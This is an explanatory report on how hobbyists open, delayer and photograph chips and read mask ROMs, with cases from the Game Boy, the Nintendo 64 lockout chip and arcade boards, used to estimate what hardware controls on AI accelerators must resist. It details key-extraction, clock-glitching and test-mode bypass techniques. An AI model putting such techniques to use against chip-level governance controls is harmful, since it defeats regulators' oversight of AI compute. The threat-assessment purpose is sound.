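# What hobbyists can read from a chip, and what controls on AI accelerators must therefore withstand

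## How chips are opened and photographed outside industry

A chip, or integrated circuit, is a set of electronic circuits that a factory builds on a small piece of silicon. The maker seals the silicon in a package, usually a block of black plastic with metal contacts. Semiconductor engineers routinely open packages to find out why a chip has failed. For at least fifteen years, a small number of people outside the industry have done the same with acids, abrasives and second-hand microscopes, and have published the results. Most want to know how an old processor worked, or to save a program that survives nowhere else. Some have recovered ciphers and keys that the makers meant to keep secret.

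Several AI governance proposals would add functions to AI accelerators, the chips used to train and run large AI models. These functions would report, limit or license the chip's use on behalf of a regulator, an exporter or a treaty partner. Examples are a usage licence, an off-switch, a location check and a signed report of the chip's activity. Such a feature normally relies on a key or program inside the chip that the owner can neither read nor change, even though the owner has physical access to the chip. The feature must therefore withstand at least what people without state backing have publicly shown they can do to a chip. These demonstrated abilities are the capability floor, a lower bound on the threat, since a government laboratory can presumably do more.

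### What is inside the package

A chip's circuits are on a piece of silicon called the die. Ken Shirriff, in *Die analysis of the 8087 math coprocessor's fast bit shifter*, explains the parts with photographs of an Intel 8087, an arithmetic coprocessor that Intel introduced in 1980. Its die measures 5 by 6 millimetres and holds 40,000 transistors, and tiny bond wires run from the edges of the die to the 40 pins outside. The transistors lie at the bottom. Each is a switch with two regions of silicon doped with impurities and a gate above the gap between them. A voltage on the gate lets current cross the gap. The gate is made of polysilicon, a form of silicon that also serves as wiring. Metal wiring runs over the top, and small vertical connections called vias join the levels.

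Newer chips have far more layers. In *Baby's First Hydrofluoric Acid*, a 2020 interview on the podcast Embedded, the engineer John McMaster guessed that an early chip had ten or twelve patterned layers, including those that aren't metal, and that a 65-nanometre chip he had worked on had about forty. The nanometre figure names the process node, or manufacturing generation, and a smaller number means smaller features.

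The connection to the outside has changed as well. Large modern processors, AI accelerators among them, mostly have no bond wires. They are flip chips: the die lies face down on solder bumps, with its wiring towards the circuit board. McMaster told an online question session, which Maloney (2021), in *Hack Chat Transcript, Part 1*, recorded, that he can photograph a wire-bonded die without destroying much, but has to be "a lot more invasive" with a flip chip. (Infrared light offers a way round this, through the back of the die.)

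A chip stores each bit as a physical difference in its material, and the kind of difference determines how much work it takes to extract. In mask ROM, whose contents the factory fixes when it makes the chip, the difference may be the presence or absence of a transistor or a via. Shirriff read pi and other constants from the 8087's ROM by looking at it. Other memories are harder to see. Some old chips store bits in an implant, a change in the doping that a microscope shows only after the die has been specially treated, and McMaster still found those "hit or miss" in 2020. Flash memory stores a bit as trapped electric charge. Reading the charge directly is possible but very difficult, according to McMaster, and an attacker would more likely trick the chip into reading out its own memory. Antifuse memory, a common place for keys, records a bit by breaking down a thin insulator after manufacture.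 McMaster reasoned that the program inside a locked processor "has to be on there somewhere," and he began opening chips after learning that the official tools would not give it to him.

### Removing the package

The first step is decapping (decapsulation), and its difficulty depends on the package. Some older chips come in metal cans, and in Hackaday's *Ken Shirriff Chats About a Whole World of Chip Decapping*, Shirriff advises beginners to buy one and open it with a hacksaw. Ceramic packages shear apart. Plastic packages are glass-filled epoxy in direct contact with the die, and are usually removed with strong acid. Visual 6502, a project that turns old processors into working simulations, describes in NESdev Wiki's *The reverse engineering process* how it took plastic chips to a local laboratory equipped to handle "very hot, very nasty acids". Without acid, hobbyists heat the package until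 the die comes free, or grind the plastic away. A laser can also burn it off, and ZeptoBars (2020), a die-photography site, listed laser decapsulation as a future project.

All of these methods risk damaging or losing the chip. McMaster avoids heat because it breaks more dies. FAFO, an amateur semiconductor lab in Munich, sanded open an RP2350, a recent microcontroller. The electron-microscope picture in FAFO's *Picture Gallery* shows deep grooves where the abrasive grains cut through the layers. The marking and copyright year were still legible, but the circuits were much less so. Small dies can also get lost. ZeptoBars (2024) lost the first two samples of a microcontroller that sells for 1.5 cents because nobody had expected a die half a millimetre across. The loss hardly mattered because the minimum order of twenty cost under a dollar, but it would matter with an expensive chip.

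The work can also injure the person doing it. McMaster and others write up techniques on the Silicon Pr0n wiki, which carries a warning that many of its procedures are extremely dangerous and that only trained professionals should attempt them. McMaster once opened a radiation-hardened chip and learned shortly afterwards that he had probably ground up a beryllium alloy, whose dust is toxic. A participant in the session that Maloney recorded had tried an open flame and stopped after setting his hair on fire. The acids cause burns and give off fumes, and hydrofluoric acid, which hobbyists use at a later stage, can poison a person through the skin.

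A chip can still work after it is opened. What McMaster calls a live decap removes only enough of the package to expose the circuits and leaves the connections intact. He has heard that chips he opened this way still worked years later. But a die can handle much less power without its metal heat spreader, or if its silicon has been thinned from behind. Experience with old microcontrollers, which barely warm up, therefore applies only partly to accelerators, which draw hundreds of watts.

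### From bare die to picture

Poor cleaning spoils a good deal of work. FAFO's log includes a picture of a camera sensor covered in dirt because someone forgot to clean the sample. Dust does more harm when software has to read the image, because a speck can be misread as a bit. McMaster finds that even with automatic tools, people usually still have to correct some errors by hand.

A single photograph of an old chip's surface may show the first two metal layers. Seeing anything deeper requires delayering, which means photographing each layer and then stripping it off to expose the next. Visual 6502 ranked delayering among the most difficult and hazardous parts of the process. There are three common ways to do it.

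- Wet etching dissolves a layer in acid. It needs little equipment, but the acid works sideways as well as down, so it can creep under a structure and float it away. An amateur posting on Flickr left a large die in the etchant too long and found that it had eaten into the silicon, the very layer the photographs were for.
- Lapping polishes a layer off mechanically. McMaster agreed with a description of his lapping machine as a very precise sander. It suits modern chips, whose makers polish each layer flat before adding the next, and suits older ones badly because their surfaces are uneven.
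- Plasma etching fires reactive atoms at the die from above. It removes the insulating glass and leaves sharp edges on what lies beneath. McMaster was still trying to get a plasma etcher running in 2020.

Mistakes in delayering are permanent, and someone delayering a modern chip has dozens of chances to make one. In 2021 McMaster said he had no good process for modern chips, partly because he had rarely worked on them.

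Photographing a chip is slow because a microscope at useful magnification sees only a fraction of the die, and the photographer has to take a grid of overlapping tiles. In November 2025, nand2mario's *8086 Dieshot* described covering an Intel 8086 with about 250 tiles, moving the stage by hand between shots. The usual problem is focus. *Control and Autofocus Software for Chip-Level Microscopy*, a post on the hardware designer Andrew Huang's blog, explains that a chip is a stack of thin transparent layers and an autofocus system can easily settle on the wrong one. Long scans can also lose focus partway through. McMaster's notes in cmosfold's *Intel 80960CF (i960)* (2012) describe a high-magnification scan of a 179-square-millimetre die in which something shifted about halfway through and the remaining pictures were out of focus.

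Hobbyists then stitch the tiles together, commonly with Hugin, a free program for making panoramas. nand2mario's finished image measures 12,780 by 12,554 pixels. Memory arrays are hard to stitch because their thousands of identical cells make neighbouring tiles look alike. Some people stop at the picture, while others read the bits of a ROM from it, either by hand or with software. Visual 6502 went furthest, tracing every part of every layer as a polygon and converting the result into a description that a computer can simulate.

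### The people and the archives

McMaster runs Silicon Pr0n, a wiki of techniques and an archive of zoomable die images, from a garage lab in Silicon Valley. By 2020 he estimated that he had opened about a thousand chips. The total still listed on Silicon Pr0n, 149 image maps as of October 2014, is badly out of date. In *McMaster die shots* (johndmcmaster, 2023), he reported "literally thousands of die images waiting in the queue", many of them from other contributors.

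The ZeptoBars blog belongs to Mikhail Svarichevsky, a technology executive who started it in 2012 while trying to make chips at home. It has no published total either, but it runs to slightly more than 41 pages of posts (ZeptoBars, 2013), which suggests a few hundred chips. A new "weekend die-shot" appeared at the start of every month from October 2025 to June 2026. Nearly all showed simple parts from decades ago, such as logic gates, amplifiers and a voltage regulator.

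Shirriff's blog is more a long course in reading circuits than an archive. He is still writing about the 8087. The news index *Die-analysis* (2025) lists a post on the chip's stack in December 2025 and one on its microcode in May 2026. The Visual 6502 project also studied how chips work, and it usually needed only one specimen of each.

CPU Graveyard's *Dieshot photos* has the largest published count, at 1,134 images. The count is a poor measure of amateur work because the site also collects manufacturers' publicity pictures and notes that they produce most die shots. Much of the rest is scattered across forums. One thread, EEVblog's *Different die pictures*, has more than 209,000 views, and many of its pictures come from one contributor's site, Richi's Lab.

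The hobby is small but still attracts newcomers. At a Dresden conference in September 2025, Wetzker described starting with no experience, having several mishaps and getting help from the Silicon Pr0n community (*Beginners Guide to IC Reverse Engineering*, 2025). The Chaos Computer Club's congress that December included a beginners' meetup, *Chip Reverse Engineering*. In January 2026, a collector stitched 216 micrographs into an image of the Intel 8008 die (Tom's Hardware, *CPU collector stitches 216 micrographs to create high resolution die shot*). But Huang remarked in *Name that Ware, April 2026* (2026) that chip reading "isn't a widely spread skill". McMaster says expertise is also scarce on the commercial side, where finding someone who knows a particular chip is a bigger obstacle than money.

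### Three levels of equipment

The cheapest level is the home lab, which uses bench tools and a metallurgical microscope, an optical microscope that lights the specimen from above. McMaster bought a spare one on Craigslist for $300. ZeptoBars began with a new Chinese model at $1,600, then spent seven years replacing its lenses, camera and lamp before buying a used Olympus in 2019. Light limits the detail these microscopes can resolve. McMaster puts the limit of his at roughly 150 nanometres, enough to work on leading chips up to the middle or late 1990s. Hobbyists can work on later security chips too, because their makers often use older and cheaper process nodes, and because the metal wiring on a chip is coarser than its transistors.

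Smaller features require a scanning electron microscope (SEM), which sweeps a beam of electrons over the surface and builds an image from what comes back. A focused ion beam (FIB) works the same way but uses ions, which are heavier and can also cut the surface. Ames Lab's *FEI Helios NanoLab DualBeam* describes a machine with both beams that images and mills a surface with nanometre precision. A FIB can also deposit new material. Chip designers use it to repair a faulty prototype without waiting for the factory to make a new one, and McMaster compares the result to the bodge wires that an engineer solders onto a circuit board. An attacker can use a FIB to cut a protective circuit or bring a buried signal to the surface.

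The second level is renting an instrument. Four American universities publish hourly prices for outside commercial users: the University of Utah (*Electron Microscopy & Surface Analysis Lab Rates*, 2025), Clemson University (*Billing Rates*, 2026/27), NC State (price list, 2026) and the University of North Texas (price list).

| Facility | FIB, per hour | SEM, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| University of Utah | $144 since April 2026, half that overnight | $70 to $90 |
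| Clemson University | $175 | $140 to $175 |
| NC State | $263 | |
| University of North Texas | $327, or $491 with staff help | $232 to $285 |

Ten hours on a FIB thus cost about $1,400 to $4,900, which covers only the use of the beam. The customer also has to find out where on the die to point it, which may take months of work at the first level.

At the third level, people own the instrument. Dealers in Germany list a compact used SEM at €6,900 (Machineseeker's *Scanning electron microscope with accessories*) and, in June 2026, a JEOL at €35,000 (Machineseeker's *Mikroskop Elektron Imbasan Raster (PC-SEM)*), both before tax. The *Digital scanning electron microscope Zeiss DSM 962*, the model FAFO owns, was on offer for €15,597. The nearly new *Scanning Electron Microscope Zeiss XB350*, built in 2024, had an asking price of €270,000 without its ion column.

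Moving and installing an electron microscope may be harder than buying one. *My Scanning Electron Microscope* (2018) describes a 1980s Zeiss whose owner bought it at a bankruptcy auction and then had to move a 515-kilogram column and a 391-kilogram console. Svarichevsky bought a used dual-beam FEI Versa 3D from an Austrian university, and ZeptoBars (2026) describes its delivery to an office in the Swiss town of Zug. The lift was 90 millimetres too narrow, so movers brought the machine in through a window with about 10 millimetres to spare, while police and safety inspectors stood by and part of a central street was closed for two hours. The machine also needs compressed nitrogen, cooling water and a backup power supply, because the electron source must never lose power abruptly.

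Old instruments seldom perform to specification in amateur hands. The Dutch hackerspace RevSpace owns an early-1990s Hitachi rated at 4.5 nanometres and had reached 32 to 64, according to RevSpace's *Absolute SEM*. In 2021 McMaster put his own SEM at about 30 nanometres in theory and 60 in practice. Svarichevsky's Versa 3D has a much finer resolution of one nanometre at high beam energy. Tiny Tapeout's *Chip surgery* (2026) reports that in May 2026 he and Matt Venn of Tiny Tapeout, a scheme that lets amateurs have small designs manufactured, used it to cut a wire inside a powered open-source chip and rejoin it with platinum. Svarichevsky is the only person Venn knows who owns a FIB, though McMaster knew of two more in garages in 2020 and expects private ownership to spread as industry discards its failure-analysis equipment. Groups can start quickly with less advanced equipment. FAFO formed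 in August 2024 after its members searched a classified-ads site, as CCC's *How we stopped worrying and bought an Electron Microscope* recounts, and it had a second SEM and a plasma etcher by the following February.

### What the capability floor can and cannot show

A published success proves that someone could do a particular thing to a particular chip with the means described. Such proof is useful because designers have been poor at guessing what attackers can do. In the Embedded interview, co-host Christopher White recalled working on a chip with a cryptographic function in about 2004. Someone pointed out that an attacker could open it and read the memory, and was told that nobody would because it would cost a million dollars. McMaster replied that reading an optically visible ROM in an older chip takes an hour or two. He did not think a high-security chip that needed FIB work was out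 of reach either.

McMaster photographed the surface of a 12-nanometre test chip in 2023, but that does not mean anyone read its transistors, which are far too small to resolve with light. One success is also little evidence of how many people could repeat it.

The lack of a published attack on a chip is weak evidence that the chip is strong, because nobody may have tried, or someone may have succeeded and kept quiet. Silicon Pr0n runs on software chosen for its access controls, because certain projects "can't yet be made public". McMaster has said that he spoke little at conferences for years because much of his work is sensitive. The published record therefore understates what people can already do. Unpublished failures have the opposite effect, making attacks look easier than they are. Ruined dies and abandoned scans mostly go unreported, so cost estimates based on successful attacks will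 tend to be too low.

Hobbyists tend to open chips they love, often from the computers they grew up with. McMaster mostly posts chips at least twenty years old, partly for educational and nostalgic reasons and partly because he expects more trouble over a current console's security processor. He chooses work based on who will pay and how the data will be used, and he thinks most modern chips are fun to photograph but yield little of value. The archives therefore contain few recent chips partly because of taste and legal caution, and partly because, by his account, those chips are hard to delayer.

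"Without state backing" covers hobbyists, independent researchers and small security firms. Hobbyists work in their spare time and pay for it themselves or with small donations. Independent researchers look for security flaws, usually under their own names, and may earn a living from consulting. Small security firms have staff, instruments and paying clients, and publish only what suits them. CPU Graveyard includes pictures by one such firm, Texplained, alongside amateurs' work. People move between these groups. McMaster estimated in 2020 that a third of his consulting was chip-level analysis, and a year later he was helping clients design hardware security modules, which are devices for guarding keys. A firm's result counts toward the floor of what controls must withstand as much as a hobbyist's does, but it is weaker evidence of what an enthusiast could do alone.

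### Shared and per-device secrets

The damage from one extraction depends on whether devices share the secret. Suppose a printer company puts the same key in a million ink cartridges, and a rival needs ten hours of assisted FIB time to extract it, which costs about $4,900 at the North Texas rate. Because the key is a shared secret, one success opens every cartridge, at half a cent each. The rival can ruin a hundred cartridges in the process at little extra cost. If each cartridge has its own key, called a per-device secret, the $4,900 extraction opens only one cartridge.

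When chips share a secret, the scarcity of skilled people gives little protection, because one of them is enough to extract it. If each chip has its own secret, the attacker has to repeat the work for every chip, and an extraction that destroys the chip leaves its owner with nothing to run. A signing key is an exception, because whoever holds it can keep signing reports as the destroyed chip until someone revokes the key.

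## Programs read from photographs: the Game Boy and the Nintendo 64

Mask ROM is the easiest kind of memory to read from a picture, because each bit is part of the chip's structure. A factory patterns each layer of a chip by projecting light through a mask, and one of those masks carries the program. Travis Goodspeed, a reverse engineer in Tennessee, notes in *A Mask ROM Bit Extraction Tool* that this process is very expensive for each new program but very cheap for each chip. Mask ROM therefore suits products that sell in large numbers. Every chip made from the same mask has the same contents, including any secrets stored there.

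### How a mask ROM stores a bit

A ROM is a grid of wires. Horizontal word lines select a row, and vertical bit lines carry its contents out. *ROM*, a set of lecture slides from the Milwaukee School of Engineering, explains that each bit's value depends on whether a transistor links the two lines where they cross. The maker can complete or break that link at several levels of the chip. *Memory addressing / mask ROM*, a lecture from a university course on hardware reverse engineering, covers four types of mask ROM.

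| Type | What distinguishes a one from a zero | What a light microscope shows |
|---|---|---|
| Via | A vertical connection is there or missing | The vias, often from the surface of the bare die |
| Metal | A short link in the wiring is there or missing | The links, if no other metal lies above them |
| Diffusion | A working transistor is there or missing | The transistors, usually after the upper layers are gone |
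| Implant | The doping of the silicon differs, but its shape does not | Nothing, until someone stains the die |

Very old chips can be easier to read than the table suggests. Shirriff's *Two dies in one package* (2021) shows a vintage ROM in which each 1 bit appears as an oval bubble, visible without removing any layers. Each bubble is a thin spot in the insulating oxide, where the metal above is close enough to the silicon to act as a transistor's gate. Elsewhere the oxide is too thick for the metal to have any effect.

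Newer chips can be harder to read because their vias can be too small to see under light. *Reverse Engineering x86 Processor Microcode* (2019) describes reading the microcode of an AMD processor, the built-in program that tells the processor how to carry out complex instructions. The researchers stripped the die down to its seventh layer before they found the ROM. The vias that held the bits were at the limit of what light can resolve, so the team used an SEM. Its pictures are grey, without the colours that help a person tell layers apart under light. Each position had room for two vias, but a chip with both would short-circuit, so any reading that found two had to be wrong.

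### The Game Boy's boot ROM

The Game Boy, a handheld console that Nintendo launched in 1989, runs a 256-byte boot program whenever someone switches it on. GbdevWiki's *Gameboy Bootstrap ROM* gives the full listing. The program clears the video memory, scrolls the Nintendo logo and plays a chime. It also compares the logo data in the cartridge with its own copy, and stops the console if they differ. Its last instruction switches off the boot ROM, which makes way for the game and prevents it from reading the boot program.

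Emulators, programs that imitate a console on a computer, ran without the Game Boy's boot program until July 2003, when someone using the name neviksti opened the console's processor and read the ROM bit by bit. Accounts of the equipment differ. GbdevWiki mentions only a microscope, *Dumping the boot ROM of the Gameboy clone Game Fighter* (2014) reports that neviksti used an SEM, and *The quest for dumping GameBoy Boot ROMs!* describes a stain and "a really powerful microscope". Goodspeed later read the ROM with ordinary light and no stain, so the job doesn't require the more elaborate equipment in these accounts.

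neviksti also tried the Game Boy Color, the next model, and failed. Its processor uses a different type of memory, called NAND ROM, with a different layout. Costis Sideris recovered that console's boot program in September 2009 without reading the die at all. Sideris interrupted the processor's clock and power just before the instruction that switches the ROM off. The instruction failed, and after several attempts the confused processor wandered into a program on a custom cartridge, which copied the boot ROM out. An earlier look at the die had found three ROMs, and this method recovered two of them. A memory that resists a microscope may thus still be open to someone with a soldering iron.

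Goodspeed's *GameBoy ROM Tutorial* uses the original Game Boy chip as a teaching example, which anyone can follow on a home computer using the published photograph. When Hackaday covered it in March 2023, in *Creating A Game Boy ROM From Pictures*, the article presented the result as a game, and a commenter pointed out that it was the boot ROM. The difference matters because a cheap reader can copy a game through the cartridge's connector, while photography is for programs that can't be read through a chip's pins. In the abstract for a 2023 talk, *Recent Experiments with Mask ROMs*, Goodspeed explains that mask ROMs are hard to extract electrically when the maker has not documented the chip's debugging protocol.

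Goodspeed opened the chip in a home lab, photographed the ROM through a metallurgical microscope in 22 frames at 50× magnification, and stitched the frames together in Hugin. The bits of the Game Boy's via ROM are visible at the surface, so the chip did not need delayering. Goodspeed saved the image in a lossless format because lossy compression slightly alters colours, which can confuse the software that reads the bits.

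That software is MaskRomTool, Goodspeed's free program. The user draws a line along every row and column of bits, and the program treats each crossing as the position of a bit. Two earlier tools, Adam Laurie's Rompar and Chris Gerlinsky's Bitract, rely on the bits forming a perfect grid. Using a fixed grid saves work on a small ROM, but on a large one, slight distortions from the camera or the stitching can shift bits off the grid. MaskRomTool's lines can follow those shifts because each line is placed separately.

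The program then separates ones from zeros by colour. It samples the colour at each crossing and plots how many bits have each brightness in red, green and blue. Ones and zeros form two humps, and the user sets a threshold in the gap between them. In the tutorial, the green channel has the widest gap. Goodspeed sets the threshold at 172 after the first 64 bits, but 151 looks better once all 2,048 bits are plotted and the curve is smoother.

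Some bits will still be wrong. A built-in check flags bits whose colour is close to the threshold, often because a line is slightly out of place. Dust or uneven chemistry can also hide a bit, and then the user looks at the picture and sets the value by hand. When everything looks right, the program exports a text file with 16 lines of 128 ones and zeros.

### Finding the order of the bits

The bits in this file are in the order in which they lie on the die, so they do not yet form a program. A processor treats memory as one long list of eight-bit bytes. A chip laid out as a single line would be too long and thin, so designers fold the list into a compact rectangle. Different designers fold it differently, and the eight bits of a byte often lie far apart. The photograph may also be sideways or mirrored, and it does not show whether a bright spot is a one or a zero.

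McMaster wrote a program called Zorrom that searches for the right arrangement. For the Game Boy it tries 80, combining four rotations, an optional mirror image, an optional swap of ones and zeros, and five ways of gathering bits into bytes. The user has to supply a clue, such as the program's expected first byte. Most programs begin by setting the stack pointer, which tells the processor where to keep temporary data. On the Game Boy that instruction starts with the byte 31 (in hexadecimal, which writes each group of four bits as one digit from 0 to F). Zorrom found two arrangements that start with 31.

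These two arrangements have the same first byte but differ from the second onwards. One sets the stack pointer to FFFE, at the top of memory, a sensible place for a stack. The other sets it to 4711, which is in the cartridge's read-only memory, where the processor can't store anything. With FE as a second known byte, Goodspeed's decoder, GatoROM, gives only the correct arrangement a perfect score.

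Goodspeed estimates that Zorrom's search works for about half of targets. For the rest, another of Gerlinsky's tools displays the bits in adjustable columns so a person can look for a pattern. Goodspeed and others have solved ROMs this way, but describe it as exhausting.

Searching for known bytes is little help when nobody knows anything about the program. In June 2025 Goodspeed presented a way around this in *A Disassembler for ROM Recovery*. A disassembler translates bytes back into the instructions they represent. Goodspeed's version also grades the result, because the right arrangement should produce a plausible program and the wrong ones mostly nonsense. The tests depend on the type of processor. Goodspeed has also released GoodASM, an assembler and disassembler that covers many types and, according to Goodspeed's abstract for another 2025 talk, lets people add new ones quickly.

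In the correct order, the boot ROM's program sets up its stack, puts zero in a register and then loops through video memory, clearing it byte by byte. A scrambled order is very unlikely to contain anything so coherent, so grading should work. But 56 of the 256 bytes are picture data for the logo and a trademark sign, which make no sense as instructions even in the correct order. The grader must therefore allow some nonsense, or it would reject the correct arrangement.

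The order of the bits is therefore weak protection on its own, because designers choose among a fairly small number of practical layouts and a computer can try them all in moments. This reasoning doesn't extend to contents that have been deliberately scrambled or encrypted, and Goodspeed doesn't claim that the tools solve every ROM.

### Why readers compare several photographs

Even a low error rate can leave mistakes in a program read from a chip. The Game Boy's 256 bytes contain 2,048 bits. If one bit in a thousand is misread, the reader should expect about two errors, and the chance of getting every bit right is 0.999^2048, or about 13%.

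Even two errors in 2,048 bits can break the recovered program. If one is in the logo data, the program will reject every genuine cartridge, because it compares the cartridge's logo with its own copy. An error in a jump instruction sends the processor to the wrong address.

The remedy is to read the ROM more than once, preferably from different photographs. MaskRomTool's manual, which ecosyste.ms reproduces, recommends this for ROMs of tens or hundreds of kilobits. Each reading will contain errors, but mostly in different places, so the readings will disagree there and someone can look again to settle which is right. Arcade preservationists have shared this work among volunteers. An error goes unnoticed only if every reading gets the same bit wrong, which happens to about one bit in a million with two independent readings.

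The table applies this to the Game Boy and to a much larger mask ROM of 78 kibibytes, or about 639,000 bits. It assumes that the error rate is 0.1% and that people settle every disagreement correctly.

| Independent readings | Expected errors left, Game Boy | Expected errors left, 78 KiB ROM |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 639 |
| 2 | 0.002 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.000002 | 0.0006 |

Two readings are plenty for the Game Boy, but the larger ROM needs a third because two would still leave an undetected error about half the time.

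The larger ROM is a real one, from Intel's Pentium II. Peter Bosch, who wrote a similar tool to study old Intel microcode, reports on pbx.sh that transcribing it and six other large arrays took only a few hundred manual corrections. That is somewhat under one correction per thousand bits, so the rate in the example is realistic, although Bosch's count includes only the errors he found. The page credits Fritzchens Fritz's pictures of the Pentium II on Flickr, which suggests that someone can read a ROM without owning a microscope.

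The arithmetic depends on the readings being independent, and they may not be. Two photographs of the same die can show the same speck of dust, and a bit destroyed by an etching mistake will be missing from every photograph of that die. Cleaning the die helps with dust, but recovering a destroyed bit requires another chip. This is easy with a mass-produced part because every copy holds the same bits. It is another way that storing the same secret in every chip helps the person extracting it.

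Goodspeed used repeated photographs to correct errors in reading the ROM of the MYK82, a chip designed for security, and has published the ROM's complete contents. The MYK82 is the successor to the Clipper chip, an encryption chip that the US government promoted in the 1990s on the understanding that officials could obtain the keys.

Misread bits are even less of an obstacle when the target is a key. At the same error rate, a 128-bit key has an 88% chance of being read correctly. If it is misread, an attacker who can test keys can try flipping each bit in turn, which takes only 128 attempts.

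### Atari's attempt, and what the court allowed

Atari Games struggled with misread bits in the 1980s, long before these tools existed. Nintendo's home console of that decade, the Nintendo Entertainment System (NES), had a lockout chip running a program called 10NES. Authorised cartridges had a matching chip, and the console accepted a cartridge only if its chip sent the right stream of data. Publishers therefore had to pay Nintendo for a licence.

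Judge Rader's opinion for the US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit in *Atari Games Corp. v. Nintendo of America Inc* (1992) describes Atari's attempts to read the 10NES program. In 1986 Atari tried and failed to work out the program by monitoring the communication between the two chips. Its analysts then peeled layers off the chips with chemicals and examined them under a microscope, but still couldn't decipher enough to imitate the system. In December 1987 Atari took a licence. Early in 1988 its lawyer obtained a copy of the 10NES source code from the US Copyright Office by falsely claiming that Atari was a defendant in a lawsuit and needed it.

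Atari's analysts went back to the peeled chips, copied out the ones and zeros by hand, and used the Copyright Office's copy to correct their mistakes. That copy served as a check, as a second photograph would, but it was perfectly accurate and included the programmer's view of what the code was for. Atari then wrote its own program, Rabbit, which sent the console signals indistinguishable from those of 10NES.

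Atari's Rabbit program contained equivalents of some instructions that Nintendo had removed from 10NES in 1987, even though they did nothing to unlock a console. The court took this as strong evidence of copying and upheld an order that stopped Atari from exploiting the program.

But the court sided with Atari on reverse engineering. A lower court had assumed that copying the code from the chips was an infringement. Rader disagreed, because a person who owns a chip can't see the program on it, let alone understand it, without taking the chip apart. Copying the program to understand its ideas was therefore fair use, a legal exception to copyright. Atari could copy only what it needed to understand the program, and could not sell the parts that copyright protected. Anything tainted by the copy from the Copyright Office did not qualify as fair use.

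The U.S. Copyright Office's *Atari Games Corp. v. Nintendo of Am. Inc* classes the outcome as preliminary or mixed. The ruling dealt only with copyright, and in 1998 Congress passed a separate ban on circumventing technical locks on copyrighted works, with exceptions that include some reverse engineering. The case is still useful to hobbyists because an appeals court said that etching a chip you own and reading its program is not, by itself, copyright infringement in the United States.

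### The Nintendo 64's lockout chip

Nintendo kept using paired chips in its later consoles. The lockout chip in the cartridge is usually called the CIC, and its counterpart in the Nintendo 64 console is the PIF. Hobbyists eventually cloned the chips for the NES and its successor, but the Nintendo 64's CIC took much longer. In *Reversing the Nintendo 64 CIC*, a talk at the REcon security conference, Ryan, McMaster and marshallh (2015) explained how they had copied it.

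When the console starts, the CIC sends a greeting that identifies its sales region. It then sends a number called a seed, followed by a checksum, a short value computed from the boot code, which is the first 4,032 bytes of program in the cartridge. RetroReversing's *N64 Boot Code Analysis* found only a few versions of this code in use, each made for a particular type of CIC. If the messages are correct, the PIF sends back two four-bit numbers. Both chips then repeatedly run the same calculation on sixteen four-bit numbers and compare results for as long as the game is on.

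The exchange thus confirms that a chip running Nintendo's program is present, which region it is for, and which boot code belongs with it. It does not identify the individual cartridge.

Nintendo disguised the messages with a rule that needs no secret key. The chip replaces each four-bit number after the first with the sum of that number, the previous result and one, discarding any multiple of 16. For the most common seed, it starts with the digits B 5 3 F 3 F, of which B 5 is always the same. One pass gives B 1 5 5 9 9, and a second gives B D 3 9 3 D, which the chip sends to the console. Anyone who knows the rule can undo it by subtraction. The checksum gets four passes, and its opening digits vary with a slightly random delay in the console, so the same checksum looks different each time. This would have frustrated someone who only listened to the chips, as Atari had done with the NES,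 but it gave no protection once someone had the program.

To get the program, the team opened the CIC, cleared away a tangle of bond wires and removed the upper layers. They expected to see the bits as transistors that were present or missing, but the array looked uniform because this was an implant ROM, in which only the doping differs. To see the difference, they needed a stain called a Dash etch, which grows a thin film of oxide on the silicon. The film's thickness depends on the doping, and its colour varies with its thickness, as a soap bubble's does.

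The stain was the hardest part to control. Temperature, light and traces of other metals affected it, and leaving it on too long destroyed the data. The team practised on old sports games, which cost 50 cents each and contained the same kind of chip. Practising on accelerators would cost more, although a cheaper chip made by the same process might work for some of the steps.

The remaining work was mostly logic. Ryan and colleagues identified the processor core and its instruction set by looking at the die. The core was an SM5, a four-bit design that Sharp also used in ordinary microcontrollers, and data sheets existed for its relatives. They extracted the code, wrote an emulator to run it on a PC, and reproduced its behaviour on a PIC, a common and inexpensive microcontroller. Their clone worked in consoles from either region, and they released a basic version as open source. All of this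 was home-lab work, though the slides give no figure for the hours it took.

A university group, Markus Kammerstetter and colleagues, had obtained the same program by another method, which they described in their 2014 paper *Breaking Integrated Circuit Device Security through Test Mode Silicon Reverse Engineering*. Chip makers often build in a test mode so that the factory can find defective parts, and many leave it working in the chips they sell. The researchers studied the silicon to learn how to switch on the test mode.

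The N64brew Wiki, on a page that carries a warning about possible errors, describes how the test mode exposes the ROM's contents. The tester feeds the chip half of a jump instruction. The chip takes the other half from its ROM, jumps to the resulting address and shows that address on its pins. Part of the address came from the ROM, so the tester learns what was stored there and can repeat the process for the rest of the program. Ryan's team thanked the university researchers in its slides and credited them with the main algorithm, so the two efforts were not entirely separate. But reading the ROM through the test mode needs no stain and leaves the chip intact, so making the ROM completely unreadable under a microscope would not have protected the program.

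Either extraction was enough to make clones because all cartridges of a type shared the same secret. Ryan and colleagues count six variants of the chip in each of two regions, and N64brew Wiki lists one of these as used in most games. A console could not tell a clone from the millions of genuine chips that behaved identically, so Nintendo could not have blocked the clone without blocking those cartridges too. Per-device secrets were hardly practical, since a 1996 console with no network connection had few ways to check them.

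Smart cards can have the same weakness, according to Lanieri's (2019) thesis at the Polytechnic University of Turin on reading the ROM of a high-security chip. Mask ROM is safer for information that isn't secret. Some accelerator proposals would use it to store a public key, which only checks signatures, so reading the key doesn't let anyone forge them.

The Nintendo 64 went on sale in Japan on 23 June 1996 (Copetti, *Nintendo 64 Architecture*), almost nineteen years before the REcon talk. Nintendo had long stopped selling the console by then, so the lock had lasted as long as it commercially needed to. But the nineteen years are a poor measure of the chip's strength. The university group had got in through the test mode only the year before the talk, and two successes so close together after such a long gap suggest that few capable people had tried.

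## Arcade preservationists against locked and self-erasing chips

Arcade manufacturers often stored part of a game in a form that was invisible under a microscope. The Game Boy's boot program was built into the structure of the silicon, but many arcade boards had a microcontroller, a small processor with its own memory, that stored its program as trapped electric charge. The manufacturer could also set a lock that blocked reading the program through the chip's pins. Capcom, the company behind Street Fighter, went further by keeping its games' keys in memory that lost its contents when a battery ran out.

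Most of the people who got past these protections wanted to preserve the games. MAME is a free program that imitates arcade machines on an ordinary computer, and it needs an exact copy of every program in a machine. *Dumping roms*, the developers' guide on the MAMEDEV Wiki, tells volunteers to trust a copy only after three identical reads and warns that microcontrollers are read-protected "99% of the times".

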